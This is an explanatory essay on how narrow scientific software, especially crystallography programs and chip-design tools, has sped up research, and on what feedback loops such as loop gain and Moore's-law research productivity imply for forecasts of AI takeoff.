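# How Narrow Scientific Software Has Changed the Speed of Research, and What That Implies for AI Takeoff

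## What is narrow scientific software, and how would its effect on research be measured?

Narrow scientific software performs one kind of research task. Chip designers use it to lay out circuits, crystallographers to locate the atoms in a crystal, biologists to predict the shapes of proteins, and mathematicians to find or check proofs. Some of these programs learned their task from data and would now be called artificial intelligence (AI). Many others are hand-written code, some of it decades old. Together they provide a long record of machines taking over intellectual work in research. People who forecast the effects of AI disagree about how much faster research goes when a machine takes over part of it, and this record is evidence on that question.

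### Narrow tools and general systems

A narrow tool is software that performs one kind of research task and cannot take on unrelated ones. For example, AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, but it cannot referee a paper or plan an experiment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman at predicting structures, meaning more accurate than the best scientists.

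A general system is an AI system that can do many different research tasks. An example is Claude, Anthropic's large language model, when it works as an agent, meaning that it plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser. It can summarise the literature on a protein, write the code to analyse the measurements and draft the article.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality from ability for regulators. Generality is about the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how it compares with contemporary systems. A calculator, for example, is better than any human at arithmetic but is about as narrow as software gets.

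Generality is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale for it from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, is at level 1. Waymo's self-driving car is at level 2 because it handles a set of related tasks, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at level 3 because it works across several domains. Level 5 would cover every cognitive task that humans perform.

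Some borderline cases are in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, among general-purpose systems because models of this type can also be adapted to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind, and to design certain peptides. That classification may be sensible for a report about risk, but it is less helpful for measuring the speed of research. All of those tasks belong to the study of molecular structure, and AlphaFold 3 still cannot decide which protein is worth studying or run the experiment. Here it counts as a narrow tool, though an unusually broad one.

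### From clerks to shared programs

Researchers began handing calculation to human specialists early on. In a lecture that appears in PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*, the historian David Alan Grier dates the first "human computers" to the return of Halley's comet in 1758. By the time desk calculating machines were mass-produced, according to the encyclopedia article *Calculation and Computation*, a "computer" was a low-paid clerk, usually a woman, who produced numbers for the military, insurance companies, scientists and engineers.

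In crystallography, the work then moved to machines. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, and turning the spots into a map of the atoms requires adding up a long series of waves. *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison*, a history of computing in the field, reports that one such sum took several days with printed paper strips of precomputed numbers. In the early 1940s, Linus Pauling's group at the California Institute of Technology cut this to between five and seven hours with IBM's punched-card tabulators, a type of machine first built for the census and business accounts. In 1953, Ahmed and Cruickshank reported that calculations that took 63 hours with punched cards took 73 minutes on the electronic computer at Manchester University, which was about fifty times faster.

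From 1955, crystallographers could also exchange code through SHARE, an association of IBM's customers. The first world list of crystallographic programs, in 1962, had 577 entries. But when a colleague asked John Rollett at a computing school in 1969 how well sharing programs between centres had worked, he answered "Not very", mainly because the operating systems differed.

The fifty-fold gain in calculation speed in 1953 did not necessarily speed up crystallography as much. Rollett wrote in 1961 that large calculations had sometimes waited up to two years for a suitable computer. For a crystallographer who waited the full two years, cutting the calculation from 63 hours to 73 minutes saved less than three days. Arnold Beevers, one of the inventors of the paper strips, had raised a similar worry in 1939, when he objected that a central punched-card bureau would need several days to return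 even the simplest result.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Task speed-up is how many times faster or cheaper one step of research becomes. Field speed-up is how many times faster a whole field produces results of the same quality and difficulty. Research productivity is progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it. Economic growth is the yearly increase in what the whole economy produces.

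These can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical laboratory solves protein structures one at a time, taking 240 working days for each. It then acquires a program that does the calculations 100 times faster.

| Step | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Growing crystals | 90 | 90 |
| Measuring | 60 | 60 |
| Calculating | 40 | 0.4 |
| Interpreting and writing up | 50 | 50 |
| Whole project | 240 | 200.4 |

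The task speed-up is 100, and the laboratory works 1.2 times as fast. If every laboratory in the field is like this one and adopts the program, the field speed-up is also 1.2. A better program would hardly help, because a project would still take 200 days even if the calculation were instant.

Research productivity is lower still if the program costs money. If computers and a programmer add 10% to each laboratory's budget, output per unit of effort rises by a factor of 1.2 divided by 1.1, or about 1.09. If funders respond by paying for twice as many laboratories, the field produces 2.4 times as many structures as before, but research productivity is still only 1.09 times its original level.

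Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year and this field's discoveries supply a hundredth of that growth. If contributions add up, speeding up the field by a factor of 1.2 raises growth from 2% to 2.004%. Even this may overstate the effect. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow steps hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy because its products are poor substitutes for one another.

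Jones also lets the outcome be as narrow or as broad as the question requires, such as the structure of one protein, a drug for one cancer, or human longevity. The measured effect depends a good deal on this choice. He cites AlphaFold as a radical gain on a narrow set of tasks that does not by itself do much for drug design as a whole, though this is his judgement of the field rather than a measurement.

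The laboratory's figure of 1.2 assumes that the program changes only the calculating. Economists call a tool a substitute for other work if it replaces that work, and a complement if it makes that work more valuable. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives butter and margarine as an example of substitutes, and left and right shoes as an example of complements. The program is a substitute for the clerks who used to do the sums. It is a complement to the people who grow crystals, because each good crystal now leads to a structure sooner. Crystal growing remains a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole project because the other steps cannot replace it. If the program could also extract structures from poor crystals that the laboratory used to throw away, and this halved the time spent growing crystals, a project would take about 155 days and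 the speed-up would be 1.5. Most of the extra gain would come from replacing other work, and none of it from faster arithmetic.

A recent case has the same shape with real numbers, although it concerns general systems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that the new code is as good, line for line, as the old. Under standard economic assumptions the researcher's total output then rises about 2.8 times. AI development also depends on computing power, which faster coding does not supply, and allowing for that brings the overall speed-up to about 1.8. So the same change at the same company can honestly go by 8, 2.8 or 1.8. (Kwa gives these conclusions as his own and notes that others at METR disagree.)

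### Why field speed-ups are hard to measure

Measuring how much a tool sped up a field means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool. For single tasks, an experiment can estimate the counterfactual. In early 2025, open-source programmers brought METR real tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole field such as crystallography, because there is no second crystallography to compare it with and its results take years. Asking researchers how much a tool helped them is a poor substitute, as the programmers' error of roughly 40 percentage points suggests.

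The effect is also hard to measure because researchers move to harder problems once software makes the easy ones quick to solve. If the invented laboratory took up larger proteins after buying its program, and each needed 240 days, its yearly count of structures would stay the same, and an outsider would conclude that the program had done nothing. The definition of field speed-up therefore compares results of the same difficulty, but researchers seldom record how difficult a result was.

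The bias can also go in the opposite direction, when people do less valuable work because a tool makes it quick. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI tools affected the speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question's wording. METR attributes the gap to people using AI to quickly build things the project didn't need, such as an interactive dashboard for their data.

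Counting outputs has the same problem, because an output is not the same as a discovery. This is true of papers and of deposits in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. A tool that makes structures easier to solve will lead to some deposits that nobody would have bothered with before. Lines of code are an even worse measure. In METR's experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and dividing by it reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to a 4.4-fold one.

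Comparing a tool's users with non-users doesn't reliably show how the users would have done without it, because early adopters differ from everyone else in other ways. Pauling's group, for example, had tabulators from IBM rent-free. Comparing its output with that of a laboratory still using paper strips would have measured the effects of Pauling's ability and the group's resources as well as those of the tabulators. Surveys have a similar problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who used AI most reported higher gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the lowest gains of any group.

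Jones suggests a cruder test that doesn't need a careful counterfactual, which is to check whether progress sped up enormously in a field where machines now do an important task vastly better than people. Economists rely on regression, a statistical method. Its central calculation on a large data set would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Economic understanding has plainly not advanced millions of times faster, which is good evidence against enormous field speed-ups. But the test cannot distinguish a speed-up of 1.2 times from one of 3 times, which is the range in dispute for most fields.

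### Explosive growth, takeoff and the case for looking at narrow tools

An economy that grows at a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Explosive growth either keeps accelerating, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last, or reaches many times its historical rate. Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at a tenfold increase in the rate of progress, with reference to the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth rates roughly ten to twenty times. A tenfold increase from 2% would mean growth of 20% a year and a doubling in under four years.

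Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative abilities or effects. Its length depends heavily on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, which produces better AI. To estimate this feedback, a forecaster needs the right measure of speed-up. Kwa guesses that AI must multiply researchers' output by about 3.5 before AI progress as a whole doubles its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the model of the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, as requiring a multiple of about eight. Anyone who mistook Anthropic's eightfold rise in code for an eightfold rise in researchers' output would conclude from either estimate that the pace of AI progress had doubled, but in April 2026 Anthropic put its own acceleration well below a doubling.

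If narrow tools could be enough for explosive growth, takeoff might start without any general system, and forecasters who watch only for general systems would miss it. Otherwise, decades of modest gains from narrow tools are to be expected, and they are weak evidence about systems that could take over most of the steps in research. Jones's model of the research process supports this second view, because in it the share of tasks that machines can perform matters more than how well they perform a few.

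*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for building narrow AI like AlphaFold and other controllable tools instead of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do roughly all human intellectual work by itself. Under this policy, the amount of scientific progress the world would give up depends on how much such tools can speed up a field.

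## How much did chip-design software raise designers' output?

To measure how much its software helped designers, the semiconductor industry estimated that a chip designer in 2001 produced about 23 times as many logic gates a year as one in 1990. (A logic gate is a group of a few transistors that computes something simple, such as whether two inputs are both on.) The estimate is less reliable than it looks, and most of the increase came from reusing older designs, not from designing new ones faster.

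The software is electronic design automation (EDA), which helps engineers design, lay out and check integrated circuits.

### From specification to layout

A chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do and the limits on its cost, speed and power. Engineers decide which functions to build as circuits and which to leave to software. They then describe the circuits at register-transfer level (RTL) in a language such as Verilog. An RTL description looks much like a computer program and defines how data move between the chip's registers (small internal stores) on each clock tick.

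EDA programs do most of the work of turning this text into a layout that a factory can manufacture. *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* (Bryant, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) noted that the main elements of this process had stayed the same since the late 1980s. Deciding what to build and writing the RTL were still mostly human work.

Logic synthesis turns the RTL text into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. IBM began writing a program for this in 1979 and first used it on production chips in 1982, according to *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000). Earlier methods had tried to minimise the logic as a whole, and their running time grew exponentially with the size of the circuit. IBM's programmers dropped that goal. They reasoned that human designers' logic wasn't optimal either, so the program only had to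 meet the same requirements for speed, area and testability. It did so through many small, local simplifications.

Next, placement gives every gate a position on the chip, and routing draws the wires between the gates. Both problems are too hard to solve exactly at this scale, so the programs use heuristics that usually produce good layouts but don't guarantee them.

Timing analysis checks that signals arrive before the clock ticks again. In the early 1970s, engineers mostly did this by simulation, which reveals a late signal only if someone tries the right inputs. For its 3081 mainframe, IBM wrote a program that sorted the blocks of a circuit from inputs to outputs and added up the delays in a single pass. The program calculated the timing margin at every point in the circuit without any test inputs.

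Verification checks whether the design does what it should, and it runs alongside the other steps. The 3081 was the first product whose designers relied on simulation for this. They found 84% of the logic errors before IBM built any hardware, and by 2000 the usual figure was above 96%. From 1982, IBM also used a program that proves that a netlist computes the same function as the RTL, so engineers didn't have to simulate the design again gate by gate. EVE, a special-purpose computer for simulation, ran a model of a multiprocessor at 250 to 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with half a cycle a second for ordinary software on a mainframe, a task speed-up of 500 to 2,000.

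IBM was years ahead of most of the industry, but by 1990 many designers were starting to work from register-transfer level (RTL) descriptions. The industry's productivity figures begin that year, so they leave out most of the change from designing gates by hand to synthesising them, which may have been software's largest single contribution.

### The productivity series

The figures come from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a joint forecast by chipmakers and their suppliers. Its design working group asked Gartner/Dataquest, a market-research firm, to measure how many gates a designer completed per year in 1990 and to estimate how much each later change in method had added.

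| Year | Change | Gain | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point: design at register-transfer level | | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run placement and routing themselves, instead of the chip manufacturer | 38.9% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (2,500 to 74,999 gates) | 340% | 40,000 |
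| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (75,000 to 1 million gates) | 38.9% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One integrated set of tools from synthesis to layout | 63.6% | 91,000 |

Output per designer rose from 4,000 to 91,000 gates, a factor of 22.75, or 32.8% a year. The two kinds of reuse raised it from 9,090 gates to 56,000, a factor of about 6.2. The layout and implementation tools of 1993 and 2001 account for a factor of 2.25, and the broader engineers for the remaining factor of 1.6. Without reuse, output per designer would have grown about 3.7-fold, or 13% a year. The layout and implementation tools alone would have raised it by just under 8% a year.

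How much of the gain came from software depends a good deal on whether reuse is credited to it. Suppose a team spends five designer-years on a block of 20,000 gates, which is the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates per designer-year, and ten chips then use the block. If fitting it into each chip takes half a designer-year, the ten chips contain 200,000 gates for ten designer-years of work. Output per designer has risen fivefold, although nobody designs anything faster. A company that needs ten chips does save work, but the total overstates new design work because it counts the same block ten times, just as a count of theorems would overstate new mathematics if it included a theorem again each time another proof cited it.

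Software deserves some of the credit. If a block exists as RTL, a synthesis program can rebuild it from a different factory's gates, whereas a hand-drawn layout is much harder to move. Reuse also requires ways to check that a borrowed block works in its new surroundings. But the ITRS working group's list of requirements for reuse also includes standard interfaces between blocks, which are as much agreements between companies as programs. In reuse, software mainly complemented old designs. Similarly, the tall-thin engineers could cover the whole process partly because programs had taken over the specialists' routine work. Software's contribution between 1990 and 2001 was therefore between 2.25-fold and 23-fold, and the series can't be used to narrow that range.

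Bryant and colleagues thought the question had no clear answer. In their account, new algorithms and new ways of organising design had always developed together, and the effect of one depended on the other.

### How good are the numbers?

The series looks more like round estimates than six separate measurements. Expressed as designers needed per million gates, the figures are 250, 180, 110, 25, 18 and 11. The last three are the first three divided by ten, so the gains of 38.9% and 63.6% each appear twice in the table, for largely unrelated changes.

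In 2001 the working group forecast that an "intelligent testbench", a program that divides a design into pieces and runs the right checks on each, would raise output to 125,000 gates in 2003, and that more abstract, system-level design would raise it to 200,000 in 2005. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) lists exactly the same figures for those years. But it attributes the 2003 gain to a suite of verification tools and moves the intelligent testbench to 2012, with the same 37.5% gain. Actual productivity is very unlikely to have matched the forecast exactly when one of the inventions behind it was nine years late.

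A Japanese working group estimated much higher output for 1999, at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic. These are more than 6 and 12 times Dataquest's 56,000. By the Japanese estimates, reuse only doubles a designer's output, so they differ from Dataquest's on the effect of reuse as well as on the level of output.

The people who published the series also wanted to quantify what design technology was worth, at a time when EDA companies' revenues and funding for academic research had stagnated. Andrew Kahng, a computer scientist who co-chaired the design working group, explained this in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) and gave the resulting cost model as an example of the group's advocacy. Semico, which sells competing cost data, reported in *DAC 2011* (2011) that people in the industry had complained that the roadmap's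 well-known cost chart relied on one company's inputs and a single design. Semico did call the chart's data accurate.

These caveats don't cast doubt on the upward direction of the series, since teams of a few dozen people have designed many chips with millions of gates. But the figure of 32.8% a year is an informed guess and isn't accurate to a tenth of a percent.

### The organiser that would have cost $342 million

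The cost model's best-known result concerns a 3-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. Designing it cost about $15.1 million in 2001. According to the ITRS working group, it would have cost $342.4 million without the five changes in the table.

The sum behind this is short. At 11 designers per million gates, the chip needs 33 designer-years. At the 1990 rate of 250 per million, it needs 750. The model multiplies both by the same yearly cost per designer, about $457,000 for salary, overheads and software. The ratio between the two totals is therefore 750 to 33, or 22.7, which is the productivity ratio over again. The dollar figures make the claim more vivid, but they aren't further evidence for it. (The 750 imaginary engineers, who work with the methods of 1990, even pay 2001 prices for their tools.)

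The larger figure is not a believable counterfactual, because nobody would have spent $342 million designing a chip for an organiser. With the actual budget, a team working at the 1990 rate would have produced about 132,000 gates. The manufacturer would presumably have sold a simpler device, or bought a standard processor and written software for it. The working group similarly warned that without new design technology, costs would become prohibitive or chips would have "less valuable content".

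If the chip was worth less than $342 million to its maker, the maker gained less than the $327 million difference from being able to design it cheaply. The true gain is the difference in value, after costs, between the organiser with the large chip and the next best product. The model doesn't estimate that gain, which may be far smaller than $327 million. A footnote in the roadmap mentions a half-joking "Law of Observed Functionality" among consumer electronics engineers, according to which the number of transistors rises exponentially while the usefulness of the product rises linearly.

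The 2011 ITRS made a larger claim. It put the hardware design cost of its reference chip, which now had 48.9 million gates, at $25.7 million, and estimated that the same work would have cost $7.7 billion without the innovations since 1993. The second figure is 300 times the first because the productivity series had reached 1.2 million gates per designer-year. The report also gives a total of $39.8 million, but this includes $14.1 million for software development, which the $7.7 billion leaves out, so those two figures are not comparable.

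Much of the growth again came from copying. Output per designer rose about 13-fold between 2001 and 2009, according to the working group's figures. Reusing blocks of more than a million gates contributed a factor of three, and designing chips with many identical processor cores contributed a factor of two. Verification tools and more abstract modelling contributed the remaining factor of 2.2.

### Complexity grew faster

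Chips were also becoming more complex. In the 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, warned of a "design productivity gap". Its chart, reproduced in Raghunathan's *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, shows the number of transistors on a chip rising by 58% a year and the number that one designer can handle rising by 21%.

If both rates hold and a project takes as long as before, the team must grow by 30.6% a year (1.58 / 1.21 = 1.306). SEMATECH's staffing figures closely match this rate. A leading chip needed 210 people for three years in 1997, and SEMATECH expected that number to reach 800 in 2002, at a cost of $360 million. After another sixteen years at the same rate, one chip would have required about 57,000 people. With Dataquest's higher figure for productivity growth, 32.8% a year, the team would still have to grow by 19% a year.

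SEMATECH's staffing figures give a third estimate of the level of productivity. For 1999, they show 360 people taking three years to design a chip with 32 million transistors. At four transistors per gate, as Dataquest assumed, this is about 7,400 gates per person per year. Dataquest's estimate for the same year was 56,000, and the Japanese group's was 360,000 for new logic alone. The definitions differ, since SEMATECH counted everyone on a project for a very fast chip, but a spread of almost 50-fold suggests that nobody knew the level of productivity with any precision.

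Teams did not grow to the 57,000 that SEMATECH projected. In an earlier round of an industry survey summarised in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, the average project had about 12 design engineers and 12 verification engineers at its peak. Most projects are much simpler than a leading microprocessor, so this is only a rough test of the projection. Still, companies clearly found other ways to close the gap, including reuse and settling for less density than manufacturing allowed. Kahng, Lee and Li report in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* that from 2007 each new generation of manufacturing allowed density to double, but leading products increased it by a factor of only 1.6.

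The working group behind the 2001 roadmap assumed that designers would use nearly all of their extra output to make larger chips, rather than to finish chips sooner. In its plan, the transistors per designer-year on a reference chip rise almost 100-fold by 2016, while the time to design it falls from 12 months to 9. As in other fields, this move to harder problems makes the speed-up difficult to measure, because a count of finished designs per year would miss most of what EDA did and a count of gates exaggerates it.

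The cost model always assumed that new design technology would arrive on time and hold the cost of the reference chip to a few tens of millions of dollars for the next 15 years. In *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation*, Kahng (2018), who had spent years working on the roadmap, calls this "in-built optimism" and reports that the industry's actual design costs had "badly diverged" from the projections. He attributes the gap partly to the roadmap's dependence on commercial EDA companies, which had no obligation to deliver the innovations on its schedule.

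His other explanation is that layout programs had acquired so many heuristics that their results became hard to predict. In one test, changing a processor's target speed by just 10 megahertz near the maximum changed its area by 6%. A placement and routing tool had well over ten thousand combinations of commands and options. Designers responded by aiming lower than the technology allowed or by running the tools repeatedly. Getting every signal to arrive on time could take up to 60% of design time, even though timing analysis had been automatic for decades. The analysis program finds late signals quickly, but fixing them means changing the layout, which can make other signals late.

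Few studies have measured the tools directly. Kahng, Lee and Li knew of no long-term study of how EDA programs had improved, so they ran versions of one leading placement and routing tool from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2015 on three small open-source designs. With a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the 2010 version took 31% longer to run than the 2015 version and produced chips that needed 13% more wire and used 9% more power. With a newer 28-nanometre process, the two oldest versions could not produce an acceptable layout of the test design. These gains are useful but modest, and because they are in chip quality and computer time, they don't show how much working time the newer versions saved designers. Part of the effort that goes into EDA only keeps the programs usable as manufacturing changes, as the 28-nanometre result shows.

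### The limit moves to verification

As programs took over layout, checking the design became a larger part of the job. By 2001, verification engineers outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor teams. Ten years later the ITRS working group described verification as a bottleneck that had "reached crisis proportions".

Checking can grow much faster than the design, partly because each additional one-bit register doubles the number of states a chip could in principle be in. Reusing existing blocks also saves less work in checking than in design. Two blocks that are each correct can still fail together, for instance because they were designed with different assumptions about power or about the software that runs on them.

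The main evidence on verification is a survey that Siemens EDA, a large vendor of design software, has run with the Wilson Research Group since 2007. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification takes roughly half of project time. SemiWiki's summary gives a higher earlier figure, steady at about 70% since 2008, and has design engineers spending 49% of their time on verification. But Foster (2013), who leads the study at Siemens, declined to endorse the popular 70% figure and wrote, after going through his own data, that he would find it difficult to put any number on the effort. The fall from 70% to half may therefore be an artefact of how the question was asked and who answered it. If half is right, software that made everything else instant would at most double the speed of a project.

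For a long time verification tools more or less kept up as designs grew larger and more complex. In the 2012 round of Siemens' survey, 67% of projects were behind schedule, a share that had barely changed in five years. In *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* it was 66%. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the share of chips that worked on the first attempt also stayed fairly stable for most of the survey's history.

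That stability has ended. "First-silicon success" means that the first version of a chip back from the factory is good enough for production. If it isn't, engineers must correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) put the success rate at 14%, the lowest in two decades. Harry Foster reported in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that it had dropped from 14.4% in 2024 to 5%.

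It is uncertain how much of this reflects a change in the industry, because Siemens also changed how it recruited participants. Until 2022 it recruited them from industry lists, including the members of its own Verification Academy. From 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience, according to *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), although the 2024 report describes a sample from industry lists. Siemens therefore advises against exact comparisons between surveys before and after the change, which weakens the "lowest in two decades" claim. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method and are easier to compare, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

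The 2026 round had 604 participants. The 5% is a share of the 320 who worked on conventional chips, or about 16 people. The other 284 worked on chips with logic that can be reprogrammed after manufacture. A large part of the sample designed processors or AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

Foster warns against inferring causes from the result. The study shows that several factors, including AI accelerators and security requirements, changed at the same time, but not that any one of them lowers first-silicon success. He thinks the scope of verification has widened, because failures now often arise between hardware and the software that runs on it. That is plausible, but Siemens sells verification tools and would benefit if customers believed they needed new ones.

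AI is already widely used in this work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using it beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated across the verification process. The definition of AI includes older optimisation and machine-learning methods as well as generative AI, so the figures mix narrow tools with general systems. Engineers use AI mostly to trace the causes of bugs, write tests and analyse which parts of a design the tests have covered. They report better productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles they name are connecting AI to their existing tools, finding good data and trusting the results. Cost is not among them.

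## Did software that helps design computers speed up its own improvement?

Chip-design software runs on the same kind of chips that it helps engineers make. A faster processor finishes placement, timing analysis and simulation sooner, so engineers can try more layouts and check more of the design, which may make the next processor better. Most narrow tools have no such loop. A program that predicts protein structures, for instance, doesn't improve the computer it runs on. Chip-design software is therefore the narrow tool most likely to have sped up its own improvement, if any has.

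### Loop gain

Loop gain is the further improvement that each unit of improvement causes in one trip round the loop. If a better transistor makes chips 10% faster, and design software running on those chips lets engineers make the next generation 2% faster than it would otherwise have been, the gain is 0.2. The extra 2% then leads to another 0.4%, which leads to another 0.08%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. For any gain g below one, an initial improvement of x eventually grows to x / (1 − g).

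The table shows what an initial improvement of 1% leads to at different gains, ignoring compounding.

| Loop gain | Added in round 1 | Added in round 10 | Added in round 50 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.35% | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 117% | no limit |

A loop with a gain below one can still be important. At a gain of 0.9, it supplies nine tenths of the eventual improvement, but it fades out unless new ideas keep arriving from outside. With a gain above one, the loop keeps going without them. How soon anyone would notice the acceleration also depends on how long each round takes. If a chip generation takes two years, a loop with a gain of 1.1 takes twenty years to reach a round that adds 2.6 times as much as the original improvement.

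The gain is the product of the effects at several steps, so a high value is hard to reach. Suppose 10% faster computers raise engineers' output by only 2%, because much of their time goes into deciding what to build and working out why it fails, and 10% more design output makes chips only 3% faster, because most of the rest depends on manufacturing. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Even if 10% more design output made chips 10% faster, the gain would be only 0.2.

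These figures are invented, but the first link seems to have been weak in practice. Kahng describes developers adding heuristics to layout programs so the programs could process ever-larger blocks in the same running time. Much of the extra computing speed therefore went into handling larger chips, and engineers waited about as long as before.

### Moore's law needed more and more researchers

Nobody has measured the loop gain of chip design directly. If the gain were above one, chips should have improved faster and faster even with the same number of people working on them. We can check this against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

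Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared this growth with the research effort behind it. They treated the growth rate as a constant 35% a year since 1971 (with continuous compounding, equivalent to doubling every two years). To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. The spending includes equipment bought from the companies' research budgets, so the cost of those tools counts as research effort.

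By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity, here the growth rate divided by effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every 40 days.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, productivity fell 8-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Counting only Intel gave 347-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant. Some of the fall may come from researchers duplicating each other's work. If output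 rises only with research effort to the power of 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues assume as a check, the 18-fold fall shrinks to about 9-fold.

There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each one took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If the difficulty depends only on how dense chips already are, the 1971 workforce would have managed about ten doublings in the same 43 years, each slower than the last. In a runaway loop, doublings would have come sooner and sooner without extra staff. Computers improved by a factor of millions over this period, and chip researchers were among the first to use them, but that wasn't enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

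The test is indirect, because transistor density depends heavily on manufacturing as well as design. It tests a wider loop, in which better computers help with every part of semiconductor research. But if the wider loop didn't produce runaway improvement, the part involving design software almost certainly didn't either.

The loop may still have helped. The 14% already reflects whatever help researchers got from better computers. If each doubling had taken 30% more effort than the one before without that help, the industry would have needed about 280 times its 1971 effort by 2014 instead of 18 times, and Moore's law would probably have slowed down long before then. Nobody knows what would actually have happened, and the roadmap's estimates of what design would have cost without new software are too unreliable to settle it, but it is hard to believe that anyone could lay out billions of transistors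 by hand.

The loop gain depends on how much further improvements to the software help engineers who already have working software, so the software can be indispensable and still have a low loop gain. Chip design would also stop without electricity, but cheaper electricity would hardly make chips better.

### A company whose tools improve its tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, disagree about when a loop of this kind could run away. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, opened the debate in November 2008 by imagining a company called UberTool that pitches a venture capitalist. UberTool has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to keep nearly all of the improvements to itself, use each version to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson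 asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then proposed a real test case, the work of computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in tools for building better tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

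Hanson argued that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to take off if UberTool could not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied later that month that Engelbart's loop always depended on human brains, which the tools did not improve. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but it doesn't produce better ones. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky compared this to using a compiler, a program that translates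 code into a form a machine can run, to optimise its own code. The compiler may become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't make it any better at finding optimisations.

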